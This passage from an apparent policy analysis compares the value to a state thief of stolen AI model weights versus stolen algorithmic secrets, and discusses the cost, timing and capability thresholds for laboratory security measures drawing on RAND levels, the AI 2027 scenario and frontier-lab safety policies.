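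Late 2026 is probably most like the case where good open-weight models are available. Anthropic's methods may be improving two or three times as fast as they used to, if better methods account for all the acceleration that METR measured. But Anthropic sells models close to its best, and open-weight models follow within months.

The one-year lag is also a guess. The next table shows how much m must exceed n for the weights to be worth as much as the secrets.

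| Thief's lag in methods | Stolen model useful for 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 8 | 4 | 2.7 |

A close rival has less to gain from secrets, so stolen weights become worth more at a much smaller speed-up. But a close rival will also soon build an equally good model, so the stolen one is useful for less time. If both periods are the same length, say six months, weights and secrets are worth the same when m exceeds n by exactly 1, which means the stolen model adds as much progress as the thief's researchers would have made with no AI.

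### When secrets become worth more again

Weights may not stay more valuable than secrets, because a leader with a powerful research model also produces secrets much faster. A laboratory that works at ten times the ordinary pace for six months makes five years of ordinary algorithmic progress, which is 2.5 orders of magnitude at 0.5 per year.

Suppose the thief starts a year behind and works at twice the ordinary pace with its own model. The gap between the leader and the thief grows by four orders of magnitude a year. The value of stealing all the leader's secrets rises with that gap, while the value of stealing the model stays at 2.0.

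| Months since the leader reached ten times the ordinary pace | Value of all the leader's secrets | Value of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

With these numbers, stolen weights are worth more than stolen secrets for only four and a half months. The period is shorter for a thief with few chips. If the stolen model made the thief's research 5 times as fast instead of 10, the weights would be worth 0.75, and the leader's secrets would be worth more than that after about three weeks.

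The reversal depends on the speed-up staying at ten. If by the sixth month the leader had a model that would make the thief's research 20 times as fast, stealing it would be worth 4.5, compared with 2.5 for the secrets. The value of weights depends on how good the newest model is at research, while the value of secrets depends on everything the leader has found that the thief hasn't. Weights can therefore stay worth more as long as each new model is a much better researcher than the last. Once that improvement slows, the accumulated secrets catch up in value.

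### How fast research might go after full automation

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how quickly methods would improve once AI could do all of a company's research. He put ordinary progress at somewhat over half an order of magnitude a year and reasoned roughly as follows:

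1. The company's chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million human workers. The first models able to do the job may need long and expensive reasoning, which cuts this to 10 million, and matching the very best researchers cuts it to about a million.
2. Each AI might work 5 times as fast as a person, and working day and night adds a factor of 3. Giving easy subtasks to smaller, faster models might add a factor of 2, and better coordination another 2. That makes 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50.
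3. Running each copy 50 times as fast leaves room for fewer of them, so the million workers become 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed.
4. OpenAI's human staff by then, perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 researchers, might be worth 200 to 400 people of the same quality. After allowing for scarce chips and duplicated work, Greenblatt's preferred settings make progress about 50 times as fast as today's. He thinks this is too high and cuts it to about 20 times, or perhaps less.

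At 20 times the ordinary pace, methods would improve by about ten orders of magnitude in a year. Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year is only five or six, partly because research would start to run into limits. Most of that improvement might come in the first six months. His range is very wide, and at the 25th percentile progress is barely faster than before. He calls these numbers wild speculation and thinks people have put only about four to eight person-years into such forecasts.

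Five orders of magnitude is ten years of ordinary progress. If all of the leader's gain came from methods, a thief that began the year one year behind and worked at twice the ordinary pace would end it nine years behind. (Greenblatt's total includes some growth in compute, so the true gap would be a little smaller.) Weights stolen at that point would have to make the thief's research 20 times as fast for six months to be worth as much as the secrets. Greenblatt guesses that the leading company would get a 20-fold speedup at the outset, with all its chips and before progress slows. So on his median forecast, secrets would probably be worth more again within a year of full automation.

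At the low end of his range, the weights might never become worth more than the secrets, because automated researchers that hardly speed up the leader would do little for a thief either. Anthropic's acceleration since the interview makes this outcome less likely, but METR measured that acceleration while people were still directing the research.

### A single theft and a steady leak

The calculation so far assumes a single theft, which is realistic for weights. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies believe they may get only one chance to take OpenBrain's weights, because the company will notice and tighten its security. When they steal the weights, the copying takes less than two hours, and an AI system that monitors network traffic raises the alarm the same morning. The assumption is less realistic for secrets, which can be stolen in small pieces. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence collects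 them for years.

Secrets stolen all at once lose their value quickly when the leader is moving fast. If the leader works at ten times the ordinary pace and the thief at twice the ordinary pace, a thief who steals everything today will be eight months of ordinary progress behind in a month, or a third of an order of magnitude. A spy who passes on each new method as the company finds it prevents the gap from reopening.

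Over the six months in the example, a perfect leak would be worth 2.5 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.0 for the weights and 0.5 for a single theft of secrets on the first day. A perfect leak, which gives the thief everything the leader finds, is generally worth at least as much as the weights, because a leader using its own research model on more chips will find at least as much as a thief using a copy. Real leaks are incomplete, however, and in the example a leak that carried less than four fifths of the leader's advantage would be worth less than the weights.

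One well-placed person might be enough for a useful leak. Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of staff at the leading American company secretly work for China, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and that this rises to 1 per cent in 2026. With about 2,000 people able to see a useful share of each month's best secrets, that would be 20 spies. Dean expects the company to cut access to about 200 people during 2027 but thinks at least one spy would probably still have access.

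A thief who already gets most of the new methods through a leak has a very small lag, so one more batch of secrets adds little and even a modest research model may be the better target. The company's priority is different, because stopping the leak would restore the thief's lag and make the protected secrets valuable again.

### The orders people propose

On Aschenbrenner's own assumptions, the calculation supports his order of protecting secrets first and weights later. If American laboratories kept a two-year lead in methods, a stolen model would have to add progress at four times the ordinary pace for six months to be worth as much as the secrets, and he expected an automated researcher to add far more. He would still protect secrets at that later stage, since Situational Awareness also calls for all research staff to work in secure government-style rooms by the time AGI arrives.

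Some people who work on AI safety would protect weights first once AI makes research ten times faster. At that point, they want security good enough that a top-priority Chinese operation to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. Soon afterwards, they want the same standard for protecting secrets and preventing unauthorised use of the model inside the company. The proposal fits the reversal well, because the leader's secrets start to accumulate as soon as research accelerates.

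Its threshold is ambiguous, though, because "ten times faster" can refer to progress in methods or to research labour. Ten times the labour may make progress only about 3.2 times as fast. For a thief one year behind with no useful model of its own, weights and secrets would be worth about the same at that speed, but the weights would be worth more than four times as much as the secrets if progress were ten times as fast. A laboratory that used this threshold would have to specify which it meant, and the two could be reached years apart.

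In unauthorised internal use, an intruder might leave the weights where they are and have the model design weapons or do AI research on the company's own machines. The value of stolen weights normally depends on the thief's chips, but this intruder uses the company's. The results are small enough to copy out as easily as any other secret, so a limit on how fast data can leave would do little to stop the theft.

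In AI 2027, the rival, DeepCent, steals weights once and then stops. In early 2026 OpenBrain's model, Agent-1, makes research 1.5 times as fast, and OpenBrain's executives worry more about losing its weights than about leaked secrets. DeepCent is about six months behind. If it had no useful model and could build one equal to Agent-1 in six months, Agent-1's weights would be worth 0.125 orders of magnitude and a full set of secrets would be worth 0.25. The executives' worry therefore makes more sense if DeepCent is already getting most of the secrets.

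China's leaders then debate whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. A year later, Agent-2 triples the pace of research. If DeepCent by then had a model as good as the early Agent-1, stealing Agent-2 would be worth 0.375, three times as much as stealing Agent-1 a year earlier and more than a six-month lag in secrets. Waiting would be the better choice if the chance of success fell by less than two thirds. In the scenario, China waits and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

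The case against China stealing the next model as well is that China would be only two or three months behind by then, and OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft slower and riskier. The gain from stealing Agent-3, which makes OpenBrain's research four times as fast, would indeed be small. A thief that already had Agent-2 would get a speed-up of 4 instead of 3 for about two and a half months, which is worth about 0.1. But the case is weaker if each model is a much bigger improvement. If the next model made research ten times as fast, the same theft would be worth about 0.7, nearly twice as much as stealing Agent-2. Limits on uploads may also work less well than the scenario assumes if models get smaller or easier to compress. On the other hand, the scenario has only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes very good, which would leave little time for several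 operations that each take months to prepare.

Dean's forecast for the same scenario has OpenBrain securing its weights against the strongest states around the end of 2027 and its secrets only in 2028. Dean is predicting what will be possible, not recommending that weights come first. By the scenario's numbers, the delay in securing secrets would be very damaging, because by December 2027 OpenBrain's best model makes research a thousand times as fast. At that pace, a month would produce 83 years of ordinary progress if nothing slowed it down.

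### What the calculation leaves out

Progress would slow as researchers neared the limit of possible improvements. AI 2027 gives the example of a model whose training cost halves every year. If AI made research 100 times as fast, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times before the improvements ran out. Greenblatt's central guess is that methods could improve by about nine orders of magnitude beyond the point where AI matches the best human researchers. He starts from the estimate that training such an AI might take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and he thinks it should be possible to do considerably better than the brain. If the leader gets near the limit, its pace falls and slower rivals can catch up without stealing anything. The calculation therefore exaggerates the value of stealing either weights or secrets when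 research is very fast.

It also assumes that progress is smooth. A researcher might find one method that makes training a million times cheaper, equal to 12 years of ordinary progress. Someone who stole it could build a leading model for a few thousand dollars. That secret would be worth more than almost any set of weights, and it could leak the day it was discovered, regardless of the company's security priorities.

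The calculation also assumes that the thief can train models with the methods it steals. In AI 2027, Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American companies but get little use out of them because Russia has no notable AI project. Such a country would do better to steal weights, which it could at least run. A country with a serious AI project may not need to divert most of its chips to run the stolen model. Greenblatt guesses that a company would do best to use about a fifth of its research compute to run AI researchers and the rest for their experiments. A thief who did the same would lose a fifth of its capacity for experiments. The speed of its research would still depend on how well labour can replace chips. To estimate this, Greenblatt suggests looking at cases where a company gave a team too much or too little compute by mistake and seeing how much the team's progress changed.

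The calculation values each theft separately, but a thief may have both assets. Some stolen methods make a model need less compute to run or perform better at long tasks, so the thief could run more and better copies of the stolen model. With the secrets, the stolen model also would not have to spend its first weeks rediscovering what the leader already knows. In the example where AI does nearly all of the research, a thief with only the weights might use a quarter of its gain, 0.5 of the 2.0 orders of magnitude, to close its original lag. If it also had the secrets, all of the model's work could go into new methods. Once a rival has either asset, protecting the other therefore becomes more urgent.

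Finally, orders of magnitude of effective compute measure only the gain to AI research. A thief who wants a model for hacking or weapons may not care about better methods, so the break-even formula is no reason to delay protecting a model that is dangerous in those fields.

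## What each kind of protection costs and how early it must start

To set its security budget, a laboratory has to consider more than which theft would do more damage. Some measures protect both weights and secrets, and some take so long to put in place that the laboratory has to pay for them years before it needs them. Protecting weights takes mostly money and engineering, while protecting secrets changes how researchers work each day.

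### What the levels for secrets demand

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a scale in which each insight level (ISL) includes the matching weight level (WSL), so the relevant figure for the budget is the extra cost of moving from the WSL to the ISL.

Protecting algorithmic secrets adds hardly anything at ISL1. The company monitors its most important computers for intruders and stops office documents from running hidden programs. ISL2 adds practices that any business with trade secrets should already have. The company encrypts its laptops, allows only approved browser extensions, destroys old drives properly and trains people to notice spying. It also takes two measures specific to AI, controlling which of its secrets go into training data and keeping them out of the software customers use to access its models.

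Staff start to notice the security measures at ISL3. The company divides its research into formal compartments, each with a code name and its own confidentiality agreement. Software labels files by sensitivity, restricts copying, screenshots and the clipboard, and monitors employees for unusual behaviour. Nobody may plug in a USB stick or leave papers on a desk. Defence contractors already work under rules like these, so a company could adopt them without becoming a different kind of organisation.

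ISL4, which should stop an ordinary operation by a leading spy agency, changes how the organisation works. Researchers do sensitive work on networks with no connection to the internet, in shielded rooms without Wi-Fi, and need a second person present to open the most valuable files. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They report their relationships, submit publications for review and go through screening when they leave a secure area. They also have to take holidays, because a stand-in may notice something the usual person was hiding. The company may even plant false information to find out who is leaking.

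At ISL5, only people with a government clearance or an equivalent see the most valuable secrets. All the work happens at approved sites, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate suppliers in case a spy agency has compromised one of those suppliers. No one may belong to two top compartments, a rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit especially hampers AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

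The ISL4 ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside servers has become harder to follow since the workshop in May 2025, because AI now writes much of the laboratories' code. A leading laboratory could run its own model inside the secure network, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant that can read the whole codebase may pass one team's secrets to a researcher on another. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to give each compartment its own copy of the assistant, with access only to that compartment's files. Automated researchers would then miss the same connections between projects that human researchers in separate compartments miss.

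Up to level 2, a company hardly has to choose between protecting weights and protecting secrets, because ordinary security measures, done well, protect both. It has to choose from about level 3, where the extra rules start to cost a lot and protect secrets much more than the weight file. Combining WSL4 with ISL2 would suit a company whose model has dangerous hacking abilities but whose methods are no better than its rivals'.

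The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether the upper levels were worthwhile. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofing and radio shielding, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against a state. Those who wanted strict rules and those who stressed the lost productivity mostly agreed that the rules would reduce productivity and that the threat was real. They differed over whether a company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

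### Why researchers feel secrecy more than weight security

All researchers need access to algorithmic ideas, but few need a copy of the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation. A laboratory can therefore keep the weights behind a low-bandwidth connection and let researchers use them through it.

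If a model takes up two terabytes, Dean's figure for 2025, and the laboratory limits all traffic leaving its data centre to 386 kilobytes a second, a thief using the whole connection would need two months to copy the file, the period in Dean's definition of a secure laboratory. The limit would allow about 96,000 tokens of text a second, enough for some 1,900 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second. That might be enough for a research team, but a popular chatbot would need far more. With 100 times the capacity, a thief could copy the file in about 15 hours.

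A one-kilobyte secret would pass through the slower connection in under three milliseconds. A speed limit strict enough to contain such a secret would also stop the researchers from getting any answers out.

The calculation may explain why the experts RAND (2024) interviewed for its report on weights disagreed about limits on output. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. The first group is right about an internal research model, and the second is right about a product with millions of users. A public service needs other defences as well. Brundage suggests that equipment at both ends of each cable should let through only approved kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and that several people should have to agree before any weights leave the building.

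In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that full protection against the strongest states would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work on security at Anthropic, said this wasn't a well-calibrated estimate. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo puts the cost of full-scale government-owned data centres at that level in the tens of billions of dollars.

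Running a finished model securely seems easier than training one. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5. By August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* described a design that could be built with proven technology. It uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and components simple enough to verify mathematically. Operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and very little physical access, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. Researchers who want to change the model every day would need a more flexible system.

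### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario gives dates for each kind of protection. He wrote it in April 2025 and based it partly on anonymous polls at security workshops.

| Year | Weights | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Level 2 | A $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough |
| 2026 | Level 3 | Still below level 3, with about 2,000 people having broad access |
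| 2027 | Level 4 after a Chinese theft, then level 5 around the end of the year | Access cut to about 200 people, then about 100 |
| 2028 | Level 5 | Level 5 |

The forecast for weights has been accurate so far, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3 in 2026. Dean expected companies to reach that level mainly by restricting fast internet connections out of their data centres, once their models began to speed up AI research and their lead over China became worth protecting.

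In the forecast, moving from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months, with the government treating it as a top priority. China reaches level 5 a few months earlier because it has gathered its AI work in one development zone, while American data centres are spread out. Most of the security professionals Dean polled thought companies would need government help, and many thought it would take more than six months. The forecast also gives the defenders AI systems with superhuman hacking skills, so a laboratory without them should not expect to finish in a year.

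Secrets take longer to protect because of spies. Dean's standard allows the loss of only one of the month's ten best kilobytes. If the company kept each of those kilobytes in a separate compartment, it could still meet the standard with a spy in one compartment, but not with spies in two. The table gives the odds, starting from Dean's figure of 1 per cent and assuming that spies are scattered at random, nobody catches them and each person belongs to one compartment.

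| People with access | Share who are spies | Chance of no spy | Chance that spies reach at most one of ten compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 200 | 1% | 13% | 43% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90% | Over 99% |

Dean's standard requires a 95 per cent chance of success, so cutting the staff from 2,000 to 100 is not enough by itself, even before counting hackers. The company also needs to compartmentalise information and make spies much rarer, either through better vetting or by catching them. Dean assumes that the last spy loses access when the company goes down to 100 people, and that the company reaches level 5 three to six months later, mostly through surveillance by superhuman AI. Without that surveillance, reaching level 5 in 2028 looks optimistic.

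Limiting access to 100 people is feasible in the scenario because AI does most of the research by then. A laboratory that still depended on 2,000 human researchers would lose much of its output if it did the same.

### How long level 5 takes

Five years is the usual estimate of how early protection must start, but it rests on little evidence. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure in brackets, as an example of the "significant time" that critical measures against the strongest states might take. Ladish repeated it and said he didn't know enough to judge it. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* repeated it too, so its frequent appearance isn't evidence of independent estimates.

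In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart described a more ambitious plan. Thiergart helps lead a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American laboratories to have the option of level 5 within three years. The three figures look very different, but they start from different dates.

| Estimate | Preparation time | Counted from | Ready by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues | 5 years | May 2024 | May 2029 |
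| Thiergart's task force | 3 years | May 2025 | May 2028 |
| Dean | 1 year, from level 3 | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to. The dates in the last column are only 17 months apart, and the estimates have different starting points. Dean's one year starts after considerable earlier work, while the other two start from companies at about level 2 or 3 and include the time to develop tools that didn't exist. However, Thiergart's date is a target, and Dean's depends on a crash programme.

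Nevo and colleagues thought a laboratory could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year if it prioritized them. These include moving every copy of the weights onto a few monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and hiring outside experts to attack the company as a real thief would. The hardest item on the list is confidential computing, which uses special chip features to keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that the available versions couldn't yet handle full-size models.

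The slow items are special hardware, isolated networks and new buildings, plus people in the case of secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that any organisation that may need level 3 or higher within several years start preparing its buildings, staff screening and supplier checks. They warn that the secure sites for ISL5 could take years to build and get officially approved.

### The latest dates to start

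The latest safe date to start preparing a protection is the date a laboratory will need it minus the preparation time. That date depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives, as two forecasts from November 2026 show. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave what he calls "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, provisionally 65 per cent, according to Digg. Two days later, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil put his median date for full automation at 2040. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

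| Preparation time | Ready by the start of 2028 (Legg) | Ready by the start of 2029 (Erdil's 20 per cent chance) | Ready by the start of 2040 (Erdil's median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2039 |
| 3 years | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 | Start of 2037 |
| 5 years | Start of 2023 | Start of 2024 | Start of 2035 |

If Legg's forecast is right, a laboratory that needs five years had to start before OpenAI released GPT-4. As of December 2026, a laboratory that has not started can be ready in time only with something like Dean's crash programme, which would have to begin within weeks. If Erdil's median is right, a laboratory could wait until 2035 to start the five-year programme.

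The two forecasts are 12 years apart, but they give a cautious laboratory nearly the same advice. Someone who agrees with Erdil but won't accept a one-in-five chance of being unprepared has to be ready by the start of 2029, only a year later than someone who agrees with Legg. The forecasts also describe different things, since Legg's minimal version may fall well short of full automation. A laboratory would do better to ask when it will first have a model whose theft it couldn't accept. For hacking, that may have been April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Preparations begun five years earlier would have started when Anthropic was a few months old.

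Starting early is expensive if powerful AI is far off. A company that spent a third of its budget on security from 2027 and reached full automation in 2040 would have paid for 13 years of protection it didn't fully need, and much of the equipment would be out of date. Nevo therefore recommends that the American government spend about two to three years developing the hardware, software, screening procedures and a small prototype data centre, without requiring companies to use them until a model justifies it. Developing these tools doesn't slow down AI research in the meantime. The prototype could also house a model in an emergency, if the model turned out to be dangerous only after training.

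### Why a late start is worse for secrets

Preparing security in advance and using it only when needed works much better for weights than for secrets. If a company finishes a secure data centre in 2028 and moves its newest model there before anyone has stolen it, it gets almost the full benefit at once. A thief may have the 2027 model, but that soon goes out of date. A secure office protects no secrets until researchers move in, and moving in does not undo earlier leaks.

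Secrecy can therefore rebuild a lead only as fast as the laboratory makes new discoveries that the rival doesn't. Suppose everything has leaked and the rival's methods are as good as the leader's. If the leaks then stop completely and the rival works at a fraction q of the leader's pace, the time needed to build a given lead is:

years of secrecy = lead ÷ (1 − q)

A rival that works at half the leader's pace falls a year behind after two years. To have a one-year lead at the start of 2028, the leader would have had to secure its secrets by the start of 2026 and begin preparing before that. If the rival works at 80 per cent of the leader's pace, the same lead takes five years to build.

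Each month without protection leaks secrets that can't be recovered. This is a good reason to take the cheap measures for secrets immediately, but a weaker reason to impose ISL4 or ISL5 years ahead. If AI speeds up the leader's research far more than the rival's, the leader could gain in weeks a lead that would once have taken years. Old leaks would then matter little, but the strict rules would have to be working when the acceleration began, and they take the longest to prepare.

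Weights and algorithmic secrets differ less once a stolen model can do research or help build weapons, because a late start on protecting weights then does lasting damage too.

### How much slowdown is worth accepting

Many people in AI companies object to strict security because it would slow their research. Aschenbrenner replied in 2024 that working at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping the results is better for the United States than working at full speed and having everything stolen. That is hard to dispute if, as he assumes, everything would otherwise leak, but it is less obvious if only some secrets would leak or if the rival is nearly as good at research as the leader.

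Suppose the rival would work at a fraction q of the leader's pace without any leaks, and that leaks give it a share l of the progress it would otherwise have missed. If strict security stopped the leaks completely, it would increase the leader's advantage as long as the slowdown s was smaller than the ground that leaks give away:

s < l × (1 − q)

| Rival's own pace | Share of the leader's extra progress that leaks | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
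|---|---|---|
| 50% of the leader's | All | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 80% | All | 20% |
| 80% | 30% | 6% |

Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent slowdown is worth accepting in three of the four cases. If security stopped only half the leaks, the limits would halve, and the slowdown would be clearly worth accepting only in the first case. The leaked share is the hardest number to determine, because theft and rediscovery look the same from outside. Distillation through a customer account would also continue, however well the laboratory kept its secrets.

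The formula treats American laboratories as one team, but they compete with each other. Brundage, who thinks security is worth some sacrifice, but only up to a point, wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If a company with a three-month lead slowed down by 10 per cent while its competitors did not, it would lose the lead in two and a half years. A 50 per cent slowdown, Brundage's example of an untenable one, would erase the lead in six months. Researchers who disliked the rules might also leave for a competitor and take their knowledge with them.

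Aschenbrenner also saw this problem and concluded that all the laboratories should accept the friction together. Ladish and Nevo go further and want the government involved, because a company pays the whole cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state steals its model. Aschenbrenner added that tightening security gradually would hurt less than a sudden crackdown when superintelligence is close. That fits the long lists in RAND's scales, because people need time to get used to compartments and to learn which rules make their work impossible.

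Some parts of the usual government approach may not suit AI companies. Thiergart said that security clearances take too long, that many essential engineers are not American citizens and that hardly any engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart also thought that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". This is a serious objection to ISL5, because Thiergart's task force is trying to make level 5 possible. Requiring clearances would help a laboratory's rivals if losing its foreign engineers set it back more than leaks did.

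Brundage would focus on protecting the most capable weights and accept that many secrets will get out. On this view, secrets are useful only because they help people make better weights or use them better, and those weights have to run on chips, which governments can control to some extent. Brundage would still protect some secrets for a time, but wouldn't set up a large joint programme to do so. This argument is strongest when the rival has few chips. A rival with plenty of chips can use stolen methods to train its own weights, even if the leader's weights are secure.

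AI safety researchers also worry that strict security may hurt their work more than other research. Much of their work consists of testing the newest models in many different ways, which is harder if few people can use those models. A laboratory that adopts level 5 to gain time for safety work could lose part of that time to the security measures. It can reduce the loss by giving safety researchers broad access through a controlled connection, but some experiments on a model's internal workings produce so much data that the connection's limits would still hinder them.

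### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

If the most pessimistic people are right that no company can stop a determined state from stealing a file in daily use, these costs are pointless. The experts RAND interviewed were so divided that nobody should be confident that level 5 would work or is necessary.

Past breaches give some support to the pessimists. Ladish cites the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost more than $50 billion to develop. Chinese hackers got many of them by breaking into less secure contractors and moving on from there. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the office that handles American security clearances. But Brundage points out that companies routinely protect the secret cryptographic keys behind internet commerce, even though billions of people rely on them every day.

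Weights are more like the keys, because people can use them without having a copy. An AI laboratory's algorithmic secrets are more like the F-35 designs, which engineers at many companies had to read. The comparison supports Brundage's choice of target, but a large model has to run on many chips at once, whereas a key is small enough to stay in one device.

Security may still be useful even if a top-priority state operation could beat it. If a laboratory forces a state to spend a billion dollars and several years on a theft, it delays that state and keeps out everyone with less money. A state that steals a model also has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$, which Ladish described with only a little exaggeration as a bunch of teenagers, took source code and 71,000 employees' login details from the chip maker Nvidia. They got in by tricking people,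 without advanced hacking tools. Level 3 would probably have stopped them, and it costs far less than level 5.

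## Security rules that tighten as models become more capable

A laboratory that can't afford level 5 for every model can decide beforehand which abilities would justify it. Several AI companies have published safety policies that work like this. The company chooses a capability threshold, a level of ability at which theft or misuse would do much more harm, and states how it will protect any model that reaches that level. It then tests each new model against the threshold.

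The strictest form of the rule covers stored models as well as deployed ones, because a thief can copy a model's weights whether or not it has been deployed. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model past a capability threshold only if it already had the matching safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

These rules let a company put off most of the cost of security until a model is capable enough to require it. They also commit the company to stronger protections before it has a valuable model and a strong motive to find excuses. But they work only if the company notices that a model is approaching the threshold and can finish the protections before the model reaches it.

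### Thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all include thresholds for AI that can do AI research.

| Company and version | Threshold for AI research | Security that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | About RAND level 4, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
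| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | OpenAI's own "High" security standard |
| OpenAI, version 2, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated | Not yet specified |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025), acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | About RAND level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | About RAND level 4 |

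In Anthropic's example, training compute normally triples in a year and methods also improve threefold, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Double the pace would be 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic says that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not apply if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the trend might then continue. This makes sense for predicting runaway progress, but it is a poor guide to how much a thief would gain from the weights. Suppose good ideas become so hard to find that Anthropic would progress at half its usual pace without AI, and AI restores the usual pace. Anthropic would not have met its threshold, yet a thief facing the same slowdown without AI could double its pace with the stolen model.

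OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High ability in AI research requires only security controls, not limits on how people use the model. It also notes that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical abilities. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI does so. That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. By then, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

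Level 4 looks low for a model that can speed up AI research. RAND designed it to withstand ordinary operations by leading spy agencies, but a state would probably make stealing such a model its top priority. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not help even teams backed by the strongest states to cause a catastrophe, and suggests that security roughly at level 4 would be enough. Level 4 can meet that standard only if the strongest states don't try their hardest to steal the weights or have joined a credible safety agreement. Anthropic allows that members of such an agreement need not guard their weights against each other.

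### Weights but not methods

Anthropic's policy mentions theft only of model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define their thresholds by what a model can do, and none has a threshold at which its research methods need stronger protection. This is reasonable for hacking and biological weapons, since a training method can't hurt anyone until somebody builds a model with it. It is harder to defend for AI research, because a rival with enough chips could use stolen methods to build a model as capable as the company's best-protected one.

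In practice the companies do guard their methods. In 2024 Anthropic listed the controls it planned for ASL-3, including limits on which employees could see training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings that control a training run), monitoring of access to "high value IP", and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. In July 2026 it stopped sharing complete risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance and now guarantees only that at least 200 people will receive them. It explained that some of the information was sensitive enough to need compartmentalizing, especially as the company grew. These steps resemble RAND's level 3 for secrets, but Anthropic takes them at its own discretion, and outsiders can't tell whether they are keeping up with the value of the secrets.

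Rules about weights would also not cover a theft like the one mentioned in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about the company's technology.

Models now produce valuable secrets that are neither weights nor algorithmic secrets. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects communications and banking. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to switch to newer forms of encryption as soon as possible. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, points out that an adversary who stole such a discovery could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. A mathematical discovery like this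 may fill only a few pages. RAND's scale for secrets doesn't clearly cover it, because RAND defines secrets as know-how that improves AI systems.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

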